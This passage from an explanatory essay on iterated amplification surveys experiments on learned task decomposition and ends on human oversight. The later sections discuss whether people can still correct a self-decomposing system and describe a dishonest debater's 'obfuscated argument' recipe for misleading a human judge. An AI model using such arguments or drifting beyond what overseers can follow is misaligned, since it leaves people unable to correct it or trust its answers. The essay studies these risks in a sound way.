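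Expert iteration had this advantage from the start. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a program to play the board game Hex. The search began with no learned knowledge and evaluated moves by playing games to the end at random, which works because every game of Hex has a winner. A network then learned to imitate the search. A new search guided by the network won 97% of games against the original search, while the original search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Learning where to search improved play far more than doubling the simulations did, which supports the case for a learned d, provided that something can distinguish good choices from bad ones.

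The Hex results also show one way to help imitation distinguish serious mistakes from harmless ones. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the search's chosen move and another to predict how often the search tried each move. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger as a player. The search tries two moves about equally often when they seem about equally good, so the second network learned which mistakes do little harm. That information came from the results of simulated games. For H′ to learn which changes to a subquestion do damage, H has to supply the information instead.

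Search is not guaranteed to improve a player, even when the game's rules determine the winner. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that AlphaZero's search helps only while its estimates of who will win are accurate enough. AlphaZero runs a search for every move but gets only one result per game, and this shortage of independent results can slow learning. Iterated amplification has no independent results, so nothing outside the system shows when X's subanswers have become too unreliable for H to improve on them by combining them.

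### Recognising a split that nobody would have proposed

A middle way between training d to copy people and training it on results is for the model to use computation to search widely for ways to split a question, and for people to choose among them. This could work because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had.

This works best when the reason for a subquestion is easy to follow once stated. A person who would never have thought to ask about cycles can check in a minute why the answer helps. Someone who forgot about flooding when comparing transit designs will see at once why it matters. The judge can then approve the question before knowing the answer, and the model can propose many subquestions that the judge would not have come up with.

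A useful split is harder to recognize when its usefulness depends on how the solver works. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes experiments in which one model proposes subgoals and a second model, the synthesizer, writes the piece of program that meets each one. The researchers first trained the proposer on subgoals taken from correct programs, then rewarded it for subgoals that made the synthesizer more likely to produce the correct code. The rewarded proposer matched the reference subgoals less often than one trained without regard to the synthesizer, but it led to more solved tasks on two of the three main benchmarks. It also led to solutions for some tasks on which the reference subgoals failed. On the third benchmark, where the order of the steps is fixed, the two proposers did equally well.

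A judge who compared subgoals with the reference would have preferred the worse proposer. The reference came from programs, not human judges, so the experiment does not measure what people can recognise. But it shows why a sensible-looking split may be wrong for a particular solver. Researchers could show the judge statistics on which subquestions the solver handles well. The judge would then be approving questions because of their results, and collecting those statistics requires the outside measure that the intended tasks lack.

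People may also fail to recognise a good way to split a question when its value appears only much later. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer new variations of joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of a Go board. A professional who doubted one of these variations could check how the games ended, but someone judging an unfamiliar way to split an economic question may have to wait years for a comparable result.

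Another difficulty is that when good subquestions are rare, even a fairly accurate judge accepts mostly bad ones. Suppose that 1% of a model's new subquestions are improvements, and that a judge accepts 90% of these but also 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 proposals, the judge accepts 90 good ones and 495 bad ones, so only about 15% of the accepted subquestions are improvements. Using more computation to generate more proposals does not change this share, but a more accurate judge would raise it. If the judge wrongly accepted only one bad proposal in a thousand, the share would be about 90%.

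The most promising version of the middle way also uses computation to improve the judging, by letting H consult copies of X before choosing a subquestion. H's choices improve as X does, so the scheme can benefit from more computation. Human judgement still limits the scheme, because H makes the final choice. If the copies cannot explain a subquestion's advantage to H, H will choose one with a familiar justification instead, even if the first would have worked better.

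### When the route is harder than the destination

Wei Dai gave a more specific reason to expect other methods to overtake amplification. To learn one skill through amplification, a system may first have to learn a harder one. Under Christiano's plan for translation, the system has to analyse phrases and represent their meanings. Machine learning systems could already learn to translate from examples, but as far as Wei Dai knew, none could learn to use linguistics well enough to translate that way.

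Suppose, for illustration, that every skill has a difficulty, and that current training methods can teach skills of difficulty 10 or less. If translation has difficulty 8 and linguistic analysis has difficulty 12, direct training can produce a translator now. Amplification that relies on linguistic analysis can't produce one until training methods reach 12, and by then direct training will be able to teach harder tasks. The hardest skill along the route determines when amplification succeeds, even if the final skill is easy. If people's explicit account of a skill is often harder to learn than the skill itself, that helps explain why building in human methods would hold a system back.

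Christiano replied that this is "a general restriction on iterated amplification". Without it, he said, the problem would be mostly trivial, because the people inside HCH could do the research needed to build a trustworthy AI and then hand it the question. He was mostly accepting Wei Dai's point. X must be able to learn each skill along the way, so showing that HCH could do something in principle is not enough.

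He added that the system would not always have to understand why a method works. If it notices that two words tend to occur together but cannot understand why, it should act on the correlation, as a well-meaning human assistant with the same limits would. A group could therefore translate using patterns learned from examples, without first working out the linguistics for itself. But the ability to translate would then come from the examples, and the human decomposition would contribute only the decision to rely on them.

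Learned decomposition could make the route easier. If X cannot learn to analyse grammar, d might learn to ask how people have translated similar phrases. The easiest route may be to ask nothing and answer directly, as ordinary machine translation does. Language models have weakened Wei Dai's example, since they learned both to translate and to discuss grammar from the same body of text. His general point still applies wherever there are many examples of a skill but few explanations of it.

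How far behind amplification would fall is guesswork. In the comments on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post, a reader called Ofer considered a version limited to supervised learning that people could trust to be safe. He gave a 5% chance that building a highly capable system this way would take at most twice as long as building one without such limits, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long. His estimates covered the whole project, but his reason concerned only distillation. He thought the best unrestricted training would probably far outperform the best safe training.

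### Human knowledge in language models

The objection also assumes that methods built on human knowledge always lose in the end, which language models make less clear. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all a system needs, from a "soft" one, that methods that rely on computation have historically beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. She doubts that many language researchers believe the hard reading, and argues that language models may not fit even the soft one, because they depend on an enormous amount of human writing.

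The loophole in Rogers's title is that Sutton wrote about researchers who put their own understanding of a subject into a system, and did not say whether the same lesson applies to knowledge that other people wrote down and a system learned from. Rogers quotes a more recent interview in which Sutton called this "an interesting question". He said that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he wondered whether systems that learn from experience would replace them.

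Rogers thinks the comparison with Go misled people. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to learn from, and get information of uniform quality. Text has to come from people, its quality depends on why they wrote it, and even text written by a model depends on the human text that model was trained on. She also describes how developers choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and compares this to the old practice of writing rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples now replace each rule.

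Her essay is an argument, not an experiment, and a defender of Sutton can fairly reply that learning from text is itself a general method. Language models did replace systems full of hand-written grammar. But that reply narrows the first step of the objection, because the record then counts heavily against researchers who write down how to think, and much less clearly against systems that learn from examples of people thinking. The hand-coded H of the 2018 experiments and the Elicit programs belong with the hand-written rules. An H′ that learns from thousands of human transcripts is closer to a language model, so the bitter lesson gives less reason to expect it to fail.

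Systems that learn from results may still overtake learned decomposition, as Sutton's question suggests. In a recent forum discussion, one participant had the impression that AI companies were improving their models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, not through amplification. Another replied that much of the gain still comes from working something out slowly and then training the model to do it faster. That is close to distillation, but it relies on checkable answers where iterated amplification would rely on H's judgement. In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a program can often check the result.

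For other tasks, Rogers's view supports the case for amplification. She thinks dependence on people is unavoidable when human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model. For example, the quality of a transit system depends partly on what its users and neighbours care about, and simulated experience alone cannot settle that. A separate reply to the objection is that Sutton's lesson is about where a system's capability comes from, not how people should oversee it.

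The difficulty for iterated amplification is that H's subquestions serve two purposes. Some concern method, such as how to forecast the cost of a tunnel, and Sutton's history suggests that a learned approach will eventually handle these better. Others, such as who should bear the disruption, help define the system's goal, and they have no better answer that the system could discover independently of people. The training rules for d treat both kinds as subquestions to improve. If d is trained on results alone, it may improve the cost forecast but also learn to omit the question about disruption, because the score doesn't depend on that question.

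## Fixed and learned decomposition compared in trained systems

Several recent AI systems split their own tasks, but none uses iterated amplification, in which a person and copies of the system produce the answers for the next round of training. Most of these systems learn from tasks with checkable answers, and others copy a stronger model or a computer program. They also run the whole decomposition each time they answer a question, instead of distilling it into a single call.

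These systems can still provide evidence on whether learning to decompose improves results, and on what the learned subquestions look like. A model that can't learn useful splits when a program checks its answers is unlikely to learn them from human judgement alone, so failure would be especially informative. Success would be weaker evidence that learned decomposition works in iterated amplification, which has to work without checkable answers.

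### Splitting and solving as separate skills

In the 2018 design, H′ learns to split questions and X learns to answer them. Christiano and colleagues expected learning to split to take far fewer examples than learning to answer. Wu, Bai and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024). They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, break each question into at most three subquestions. They then trained one copy of Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model, to write the same subquestions, and another to solve the questions given the subquestions. Each trained copy then did its own step while GPT-3.5 did the other.

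The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage of text) and Bamboogle (125 questions that each combine two simpler ones):

| Who splits | Who solves | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Original Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
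| GPT-3.5 | Original Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna trained to solve | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

The student trained to split problems came close to its teacher on all three tests, but the student trained to solve them fell far short. Wu and colleagues conclude that splitting is easier to distill because it requires less knowledge. DROP supports this well, since training closed nearly all of Vicuna's gap with its teacher in splitting but made it worse at solving. GSM8K is weaker evidence because Vicuna could already split those problems almost as well as GPT-3.5 before training, which left little to learn, and because training improved its solving by 21 points.

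Splitting also transferred between subjects better than solving did. For this test, Wu and colleagues trained only on subquestions that had led GPT-3.5 to the right answer. Splitters trained on one subject did at least as well on the other as before training. One trained on GSM8K scored 51.1 on DROP, compared with 58.0 for one trained on DROP itself, and one trained on DROP scored 63.2 on GSM8K, hardly better than the original Vicuna's 62.9. The solvers did much worse outside their own subject. The one trained on GSM8K scored 8.0 on DROP, and the one trained on DROP scored 11.3 on GSM8K.

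How much a better splitter helps depends on the solver. Replacing the original Vicuna with the trained splitter added 2 points on GSM8K when Vicuna solved the problems, 9.5 when GPT-3.5 did and 3 when GPT-4 did. On DROP the gains were 6.8, 14.6 and 1.6. A weak solver gets many of the pieces wrong even when they are sensible, and a strong one can often manage without good pieces. This suggests a learned decomposition is most valuable on questions just beyond what the solver can do alone, which are the questions iterated amplification targets in each round.

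Training Vicuna to split problems also reduced its score as a solver on GSM8K from 28.4 to 6.0. A single model trained for both jobs, as Evans and colleagues suggested, would probably need continued training on both.

Wu and colleagues had their models choose all the subquestions at once, whereas H in iterated amplification reads each answer before asking the next question. When they tried choosing subquestions one at a time with GPT-3.5, the score on GSM8K fell from 65.1 to 62.9 and the number of input tokens more than doubled. On Bamboogle the two methods differed by one question. The parts of these short problems rarely depend on one another, so these results are weak evidence about questions where the first answer determines what to ask next.

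### How a recursive language model works

Newer models can split much larger tasks without any training for the role. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, released in December 2025 and extended in 2026, describe a way of running an ordinary language model so that it can call language models on parts of its own input:

1. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model the input's length, shows it a short extract and explains how to read the rest.
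2. The model writes code to examine the input, for example by printing a passage, searching for a word or cutting the text into sections.
3. The code can send any piece of the input to a language model with a question. It can do this inside a loop, so a few lines can start thousands of calls. The answers go into variables.
4. The program runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever the code prints. The model then writes more code.
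5. The loop ends when the model names its final answer. The answer can be a variable, so it can be longer than anything the model could write out at once.

The called models answer directly in the basic version, but in deeper versions they get their own Python sessions and can make further calls. The calls can go to a different model. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls.

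People fix the Python session, the function for making calls, the depth limit and the instructions. The model decides how to split the input, what to ask about each piece and how to combine the answers. But the instructions include worked examples of splitting, so GPT-5's choices are not independent of human suggestions. One example cuts a text into equal chunks and asks the same question about each. Another goes through a book section by section while keeping notes, and a third divides a document at its headings and summarises each part.

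Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a large collection of code. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers are scattered through 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires a model to classify thousands of short questions, such as those asking for a place or a number, and then compare the totals. OOLONG-Pairs asks for every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions. These are the results with GPT-5:

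| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising whenever the context fills up | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls allowed | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
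| Recursive model, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents exceeded its context, the amount of text it can read at once. The version without calls separates the benefit of writing code from that of splitting. On BrowseComp-Plus, code alone reached 88.0, and calls added about five correct answers out of 150. On OOLONG, calls added 20 points. On that task, a keyword search can't reliably tell whether a question asks for a person or a place, so some model has to read nearly every line.

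More calls did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba, scored 66.0 on CodeQA without calls, 56.0 with one level of calls and 44.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute its worse results with more levels to errors in the code it wrote, since each called model with its own session can make the same kind of error.

### The splits that models choose

The models usually inspected the input first, then narrowed it down or divided it. For example, one BrowseComp-Plus task was to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew made with fish. GPT-5 guessed that the stew was *dinengdeng*, from the Philippines, and searched the documents for that name and several related words. It found a promising article, called a model to read it, and made two more calls to check the answer. The run cost about eight cents.

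For an OOLONG question about 3,182 short items, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that made a separate call for each line. It made hundreds or thousands of calls on simple tasks like this, whereas GPT-5 made about ten. The researchers had to add a warning about the cost of calls to its instructions. On an OOLONG-Pairs question, Qwen3-Coder built what appeared to be the right list at the first attempt and stored it in a variable, but then regenerated the answer several times and finally gave a wrong one without using the stored list.

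On OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues varied the worked examples in GPT-5's instructions and classified its first attempt to split each task. The examples greatly improved both the first attempt and the final score, even when they were unrelated to the task. Models often recovered from a poor first split, but the first split was still important to the overall result. In iterated amplification, this would be a reason to spend more of H's limited time on the first subquestion than on later ones.

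The experiment also makes the distinction between fixed and learned decomposition less clear. GPT-5's weights did not change between these runs, yet a few lines of human writing changed how it split the task. A designer could use such examples to keep a learned decomposition close to human practice. But the effect might weaken if reward-based training favored decompositions less like human ones, which this experiment did not test.

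### Plans written by people

Zhang and colleagues also compared a model's own plan fairly directly with one that people wrote. They tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of linked subproblems. Under the written plan, the coordinating model must list the subproblems and their dependencies, send each subproblem to a fresh call once its inputs are ready, check every answer, and assemble the result from the checked answers. It must not do any of the mathematics itself.

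| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, similar written plan | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive model, its own plan | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive model, written plan | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

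The written plan beat the model's own plan in every subject. In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 did much worse with its own plan than without splitting the problems at all. The written plan includes repeated warnings against solving the problems in code instead of delegating them, so this was probably a common mistake.

This is limited evidence for fixed decomposition. The problems already consist of separate pieces, and the plan tells the model to copy each piece word for word, so nobody has to discover a good split. GPT-5.2 was not trained as a coordinator, and a model with that training might have closed the gap. Checking every answer also takes extra calls, so the two versions probably used different amounts of computation. The plan also leaves the content of the subquestions to the model, which makes it more like instructions an organisation might give all its staff than like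 the Elicit programs, whose developers wrote the individual questions.

The other fixed method in these experiments, summarising whenever the context fills up, offers a rough comparison of costs. With Qwen3-Coder, the same model did the work under both methods:

| Task | Summarising: score | Average cost | Recursive model: score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 50.0 | $1.26 | 56.0 | $0.92 |
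| BrowseComp-Plus | 38.0 | $8.98 | 44.7 | $0.84 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.3 | $0.05 | 23.1 | $1.02 |

The recursive model did better than summarising and cost less on the first two tasks. On the third, it did far better but cost 20 times as much. Summarising is a weak baseline for the third task because it discards details that the task requires. A developer who knew the task would write a program that classifies each line with a model call, then finds the matching pairs in code. The recursive model came up with much the same program on its own. Using it would save developers from writing a new program for each task, but that doesn't imply that its program is better than theirs.

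### Training a model to call itself

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models for the role. For the first, they collected 2,250 transcripts of Qwen3-Coder working as a recursive model. They discarded those that scored zero or ended after one step, repaired some common formatting mistakes with a script, and trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 of the rest. They trained it only on the coordinating model's decisions, assuming that answering a call takes no special skill. Across the four tasks above, which were unrelated to the training tasks, the trained model improved on the original Qwen3-8B in the same role by a median of 28%. It was also more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes.

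This is close to how H′ learns, except that the transcripts came from a larger model and the researchers chose which to keep by score. Some of the improvement had little to do with better subquestions. In the original transcripts, 16% of the steps misused the command for giving a final answer, so a student could improve a good deal just by learning to use the session's commands correctly.

The second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its task, MRCRv2, involves finding and reproducing particular passages in a long text. It trained for 150 steps on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two relevant passages. The improvement carried over to test texts of 512,000 to one million tokens with eight relevant passages.

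Reward on final answers can therefore teach a model to split inputs in a way that works well beyond its training range. The fixed part of the system probably explains some of this generalization. The coordinating model never reads the whole text, so a long input looks much the same to it as a short one, and a loop that searches 64,000 tokens will also search a million. A loop written by a programmer would work on longer inputs for the same reason. The result also covers only longer versions of the same task.

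### The same traces with and without separate contexts

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, ran a control close to the one Evans and colleagues had proposed, in which a model learns the same steps but writes them all out in one go. They did not use distillation.

The task is to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A program produced a full trace of each calculation, including every function call and the value it returned. Two six-layer transformers were trained on the same traces. One read everything written so far, while the other read only the current call and any answers returned to it, because the system opened a fresh context for each call.

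A fixed rule determines what information each call can access. By imitating the program, both models learned when to make a call, what to ask and how to use the reply. Neither model had to invent a decomposition, so the experiment compares two ways of carrying out a given one.

Yang and colleagues first explain why the difference should hardly matter on familiar problems. Let Π(x) be the part of a trace x that belongs to the current call. The correct next step depends only on Π(x), so it equals g(Π(x)) for some rule g. The model with separate contexts receives Π(x) directly. The model that reads the whole trace must compute Π(x), but the researchers prove that a transformer can do this with a few extra layers and a constant factor more parameters.

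Suppose that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n training examples, and that a correct rule takes L bits to describe. A standard result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With L = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.7%. If reading everything doubled the length of the correct rule, the limit would rise to about 1.4%, and more data would lower it again.

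The guarantee doesn't apply to examples from a different source. If some value early in the trace always equals the final answer during training, then "copy that value" is shorter than the correct rule and fits the data equally well. A model that reads the whole trace can learn this shortcut, while a model that can't see the value has to learn the calculation. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model that reads the whole trace finds a rule shorter than any that uses only the current call, it must fail on some subproblem from its own training data when that subproblem appears alone.

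The experiments agreed with the theory. On new problems like those in training, both models became nearly perfect, although the one with separate contexts needed fewer examples. The researchers then trained both on traces below a length limit of 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones:

| Trace length, as a multiple of the limit | Separate contexts | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
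| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit at random would be right about 10% of the time, so the model that read everything was useless at twice the limit. To find out what such models learn, the researchers planted six kinds of shortcut in the training data and removed them for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7% with everything visible, but stayed between 86.0% and 99.7% with separate contexts. When the shortcut was to copy an earlier value, the model that saw everything gave that value 92.7% of the time.

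The answer to Evans and colleagues' question seems to be that writing out the steps works about as well on familiar problems and much worse on longer ones. GPT-5.2's results are consistent with this. A written plan helped when each piece had its own call, but it lowered the overall score when the model worked through everything in one context. Distillation would risk losing the protection of separate contexts, because a single call has only one.

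Yang and colleagues also present their result as a limit on the bitter lesson. They agree with Sutton that a more general learner has little disadvantage on familiar problems, but argue that on unfamiliar ones "seeing more can make the wrong rule easier to learn". The structure they built in assumes only that a subproblem's answer doesn't depend on where the subproblem came from. This is quite different from the human knowledge in Sutton's examples, since it doesn't specify how to evaluate an expression.

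That assumption is true by definition in arithmetic but often false for the questions people care about. Whether a bus route is "useful" may depend on why someone is asking, and a call that isn't given the reason may answer the wrong question. The experiment also used small models and artificial data, and larger models trained on more varied material might learn fewer shortcuts. Separate contexts also don't help with unfamiliar subproblems. Accuracy fell to 76.4% on the longest traces because some individual calls were longer than any in training.

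### Coordinators trained to create subagents

In some commercial systems, one model, the coordinator, now divides a task among "subagents", other models that it creates and instructs while it works. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviews these systems and identifies Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the most openly documented commercial case of a coordinator trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run several agents on a task, but their public documentation does not show that either company trained a coordinator this way.

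Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 coordinated steps. In its training method, which Moonshot calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, a coordinator learns how to divide the work and when to create subagents, within limits that people set. A training measure called Critical Steps separates real parallel progress from activity that only looks parallel, so the coordinator gains nothing by creating subagents that don't move the work forward. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

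A measure that rewards parallel progress could change the form of a decomposition as well as its quality. It favours splits whose parts can run at the same time, even where a careful person would wait for one answer before choosing the next question. The human method in iterated amplification is sequential, so a coordinator trained on this measure might move away from that method to gain speed, without becoming more accurate.

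*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5 and nine other models as coordinators on 400 problems of eight kinds, including mathematics, web research and diagnosing system failures. All ten used the same framework and pool of subagents. The coordinators could not use tools or answer the problems themselves, and the framework hid part of each task from them, so success depended on how they divided the work.

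Kimi K2.5 came ninth, with an average score of 32.8, compared with 50.5 for the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It came second on two kinds of problem that depend on assigning work well, system failures (8.8 to GPT-5.4's 10.0) and a treasure-hunting game (8.3 to 10.3). It also ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number.

This is not a fair test of Moonshot's training method. The models differ in many other ways, Kimi K2.5 was working in an unfamiliar framework, and the test didn't include a version of it without the coordinator training. Still, the results suggest that such training doesn't guarantee good coordination in a new setting. Kimi K2.5 may have run so many subagents at once because it learned to do so in training and continued where this was less useful, although other explanations are possible.

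For comparison, Gao and colleagues had six models from the subagent pool work alone. Their averages ranged from 17.9 to 24.4, below those of all ten coordinators. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 33.1 as a coordinator and 23.8 alone. But as a coordinator it could assign work to other models and use more computation, so the gap is not due only to splitting the task.

Gao and colleagues used a language model to rate how well each coordinator split the task, assigned the pieces and combined the results. Combining the results consistently got the lowest ratings. Research on learned decomposition tends to focus on which subquestions to ask, but a model could learn to ask excellent subquestions and still combine the answers poorly.

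Gao and colleagues also improved coordinators without changing their weights. Their method, SwarmExp, extracts lessons from earlier runs, including useful skills and each subagent model's strengths, and adds them to the coordinator's instructions. Performance rose on several kinds of task. This is learned decomposition stored as text, much like Saunders's database entry about vases.

None of these results compares a trained coordinator with a hand-written workflow at equal compute. A fair comparison would use the same underlying model and subagents for both, give each the same token budget, and let developers adjust the workflow on the same practice problems the coordinator trained on. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of a trained coordinator's performance comes from splitting tasks better and how much from a stronger model or a larger budget.

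### How different the learned splits are

None of these studies measures how much a system's subquestions differ from those people would ask, but most of their examples look familiar. For a DROP question about how many field goals two teams kicked in the first half, the original Vicuna asked which teams had played and who was leading at the end. After training, it asked one question per team, about how many field goals that team had kicked in the first half. A Vicuna trained only on mathematics problems asked the same two questions. Training moved the subquestions towards what a sensible person would ask, which is expected because the teacher had learned from human writing.

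The recursive models' oddest choices were to make 3,182 separate queries to compare two totals and to regenerate a finished answer several times. No person would make that many queries, but someone with unlimited copies of themselves might well give one line to each copy, so the split isn't inhuman by the standard of HCH. Ought designed its trees of workers to allow this kind of procedure. Regenerating the answer is harder to defend, but Qwen3-Coder had no training for the role, so the mistake came from a lack of training rather than from drift.

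These familiar examples are weak evidence that learned decompositions stay close to human ones, because most of the systems had little opportunity to drift. GPT-5 worked from human examples, the Vicuna splitters imitated another model, and the reinforcement learning on MRCRv2 lasted only 150 steps. Kimi K2.5 is the most relevant case because it is a commercial system whose coordinator learned from reward, but the public evidence covers the scale of its work, not the content of its subquestions.

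The closest earlier results come from Ought's GPT-2 system and the solver-aware experiments. Both compared a model's steps with reference steps, but neither followed a model through repeated rounds to see whether the gap kept growing.

Researchers already have some of the materials for such a study, including QDMR, a widely used dataset mentioned by Wu and colleagues that pairs complex questions with ordered lists of subquestions. An experimenter could train a model by imitation to split those questions, continue training it on right answers alone, and collect its subquestions at regular intervals. People would have to judge the subquestions, because an exact-match count would treat "How old is Messi?" and "What is Messi's age?" as different questions. They would decide whether each new subquestion was one they would have asked, one they would accept after seeing it, or one whose purpose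 they could not work out. If the last group grew while the model's scores improved, that would be direct evidence of drift.

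## Can people still follow a decomposition the model has learned?

Someone who reads the subquestion "How long is the cycle containing a?" may not know what a cycle is. Or they may be able to check that the answer is 5 without seeing how it helps with a thirteenth power. They may understand both and still have no idea whether a million such questions add up to a right answer. "Following" a decomposition can therefore mean at least four things:

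| What a person might understand | In the permutation example |
|---|---|
| A single step | What the question about the cycle means, and whether 5 is the right answer |
| The reason for the step | Thirteen applications have the same effect as three, so the cycle length saves work |
| The whole tree | Every question asked on the way to σ¹³(a), and how the answers combine |
| The model's internal computation | What the network does between receiving σ¹³(a) and producing d |

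People can have one kind of understanding without the others. For example, a reader can verify every line of a long proof without seeing why its author took that route.

The safety argument for amplification relies on people understanding single steps and the reasons for them. In a 2019 account of Christiano's agenda, Chi Nguyen writes that HCH starts from human reasoning, so people can understand and approve how it breaks down tasks, and that supporters hope this makes it corrigible. Nobody has to understand the whole tree, which would be far too large to read for a hard question. People don't have to understand the network's internal computation either, since Christiano and colleagues expected X to work quite differently from H.

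In Nguyen's account, the amplified system, meaning H together with many copies of X, still has to make sure that X learned what it was meant to learn from the tree. The amplified system should know what the newly trained model is about to do and why. This seems possible because the amplified system has much more computation than the single model it oversees, though Nguyen says the idea was still vague. Christiano commented on an early draft that a person without such help "won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all".

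People vouch for the steps, and the amplified system is the basis for trusting the model. If a model learns to choose the steps as well, the amplified system's standard for a reasonable step also comes from training. People can then vouch for the arrangement only if they can still follow the steps the model has learned to take.

### Who corrects a system that runs its own steps

Nguyen expected AI systems to run amplification and distillation themselves eventually, because developers who kept people involved would probably fall behind. Even before then, researchers might find a way to train a system to split tasks without human interaction. Nguyen disagreed with Ajeya Cotra's description of amplification as "an interactive process directed by human decisions", finding it plausible only until the system has learned how to split tasks.

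Christiano reviewed only the first third to half of Nguyen's account, and his comments stop before this passage, so they don't show whether he agrees with it. In the part he reviewed, he said that amplification and distillation are just programs that call X, and that the aim is a process "that doesn't require ongoing work". But a process can run without constant attention and still use new human transcripts, so his comment doesn't establish how long people would keep choosing subquestions.

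The account describes iterated amplification as a search for an AI system that people can still correct while it is running. A reader asked in what sense "we" can correct anything if another AI system does the overseeing. One reply was that the people in charge could still tell the system to stop so they could modify its algorithm, and the system would let them.

This reply covers the system's willingness to accept correction, but people also need to know when to intervene and what to change. Suppose a system comparing transit designs has stopped asking about maintenance. The fix is obvious and the system would accept it, but someone first has to notice that the question is missing from the transcript. If the system has started asking questions that nobody understands, people can switch it off, restore an earlier version or retrain it on human subquestions. They can do any of these without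 understanding the questions, but restoring or retraining also discards anything useful the system had learned. To keep the good questions and remove the bad ones, people have to understand what each is for.

### Trees in which nobody can find the flaw

A tree can mislead people even when they understand every step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this problem in tests of debate, a method related to amplification, in which two AI systems defend different answers and a human judge decides between them. In the tests, people played the debaters and the questions came from physics. The debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an "obfuscated argument" and thought it might limit amplification as well as debate.

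Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a code-breaking challenge. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any factors picks a threshold and claims that there is no prime factor below it and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range, and nearly every piece that a judge checks will contain no factor, as claimed.

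Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that the proof of the quick test is easy to check. They worried more about the physics arguments, because they could not tell the dishonest trees from honest ones by their form. Honest trees were also long and depended on many steps being right. Two honest trees each had about 30 nodes with less than half of the argument written out. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to decide correctly at the ends of the branches, which they considered unreasonable.

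They also gave a recipe for building such arguments in formal logic. Suppose that F is false and a debater has to defend it:

1. Pick a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and claim both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one claim is false. If A is false, it is the claim "A". If A is true, it is the claim "A implies F", because a true statement cannot imply a false one.
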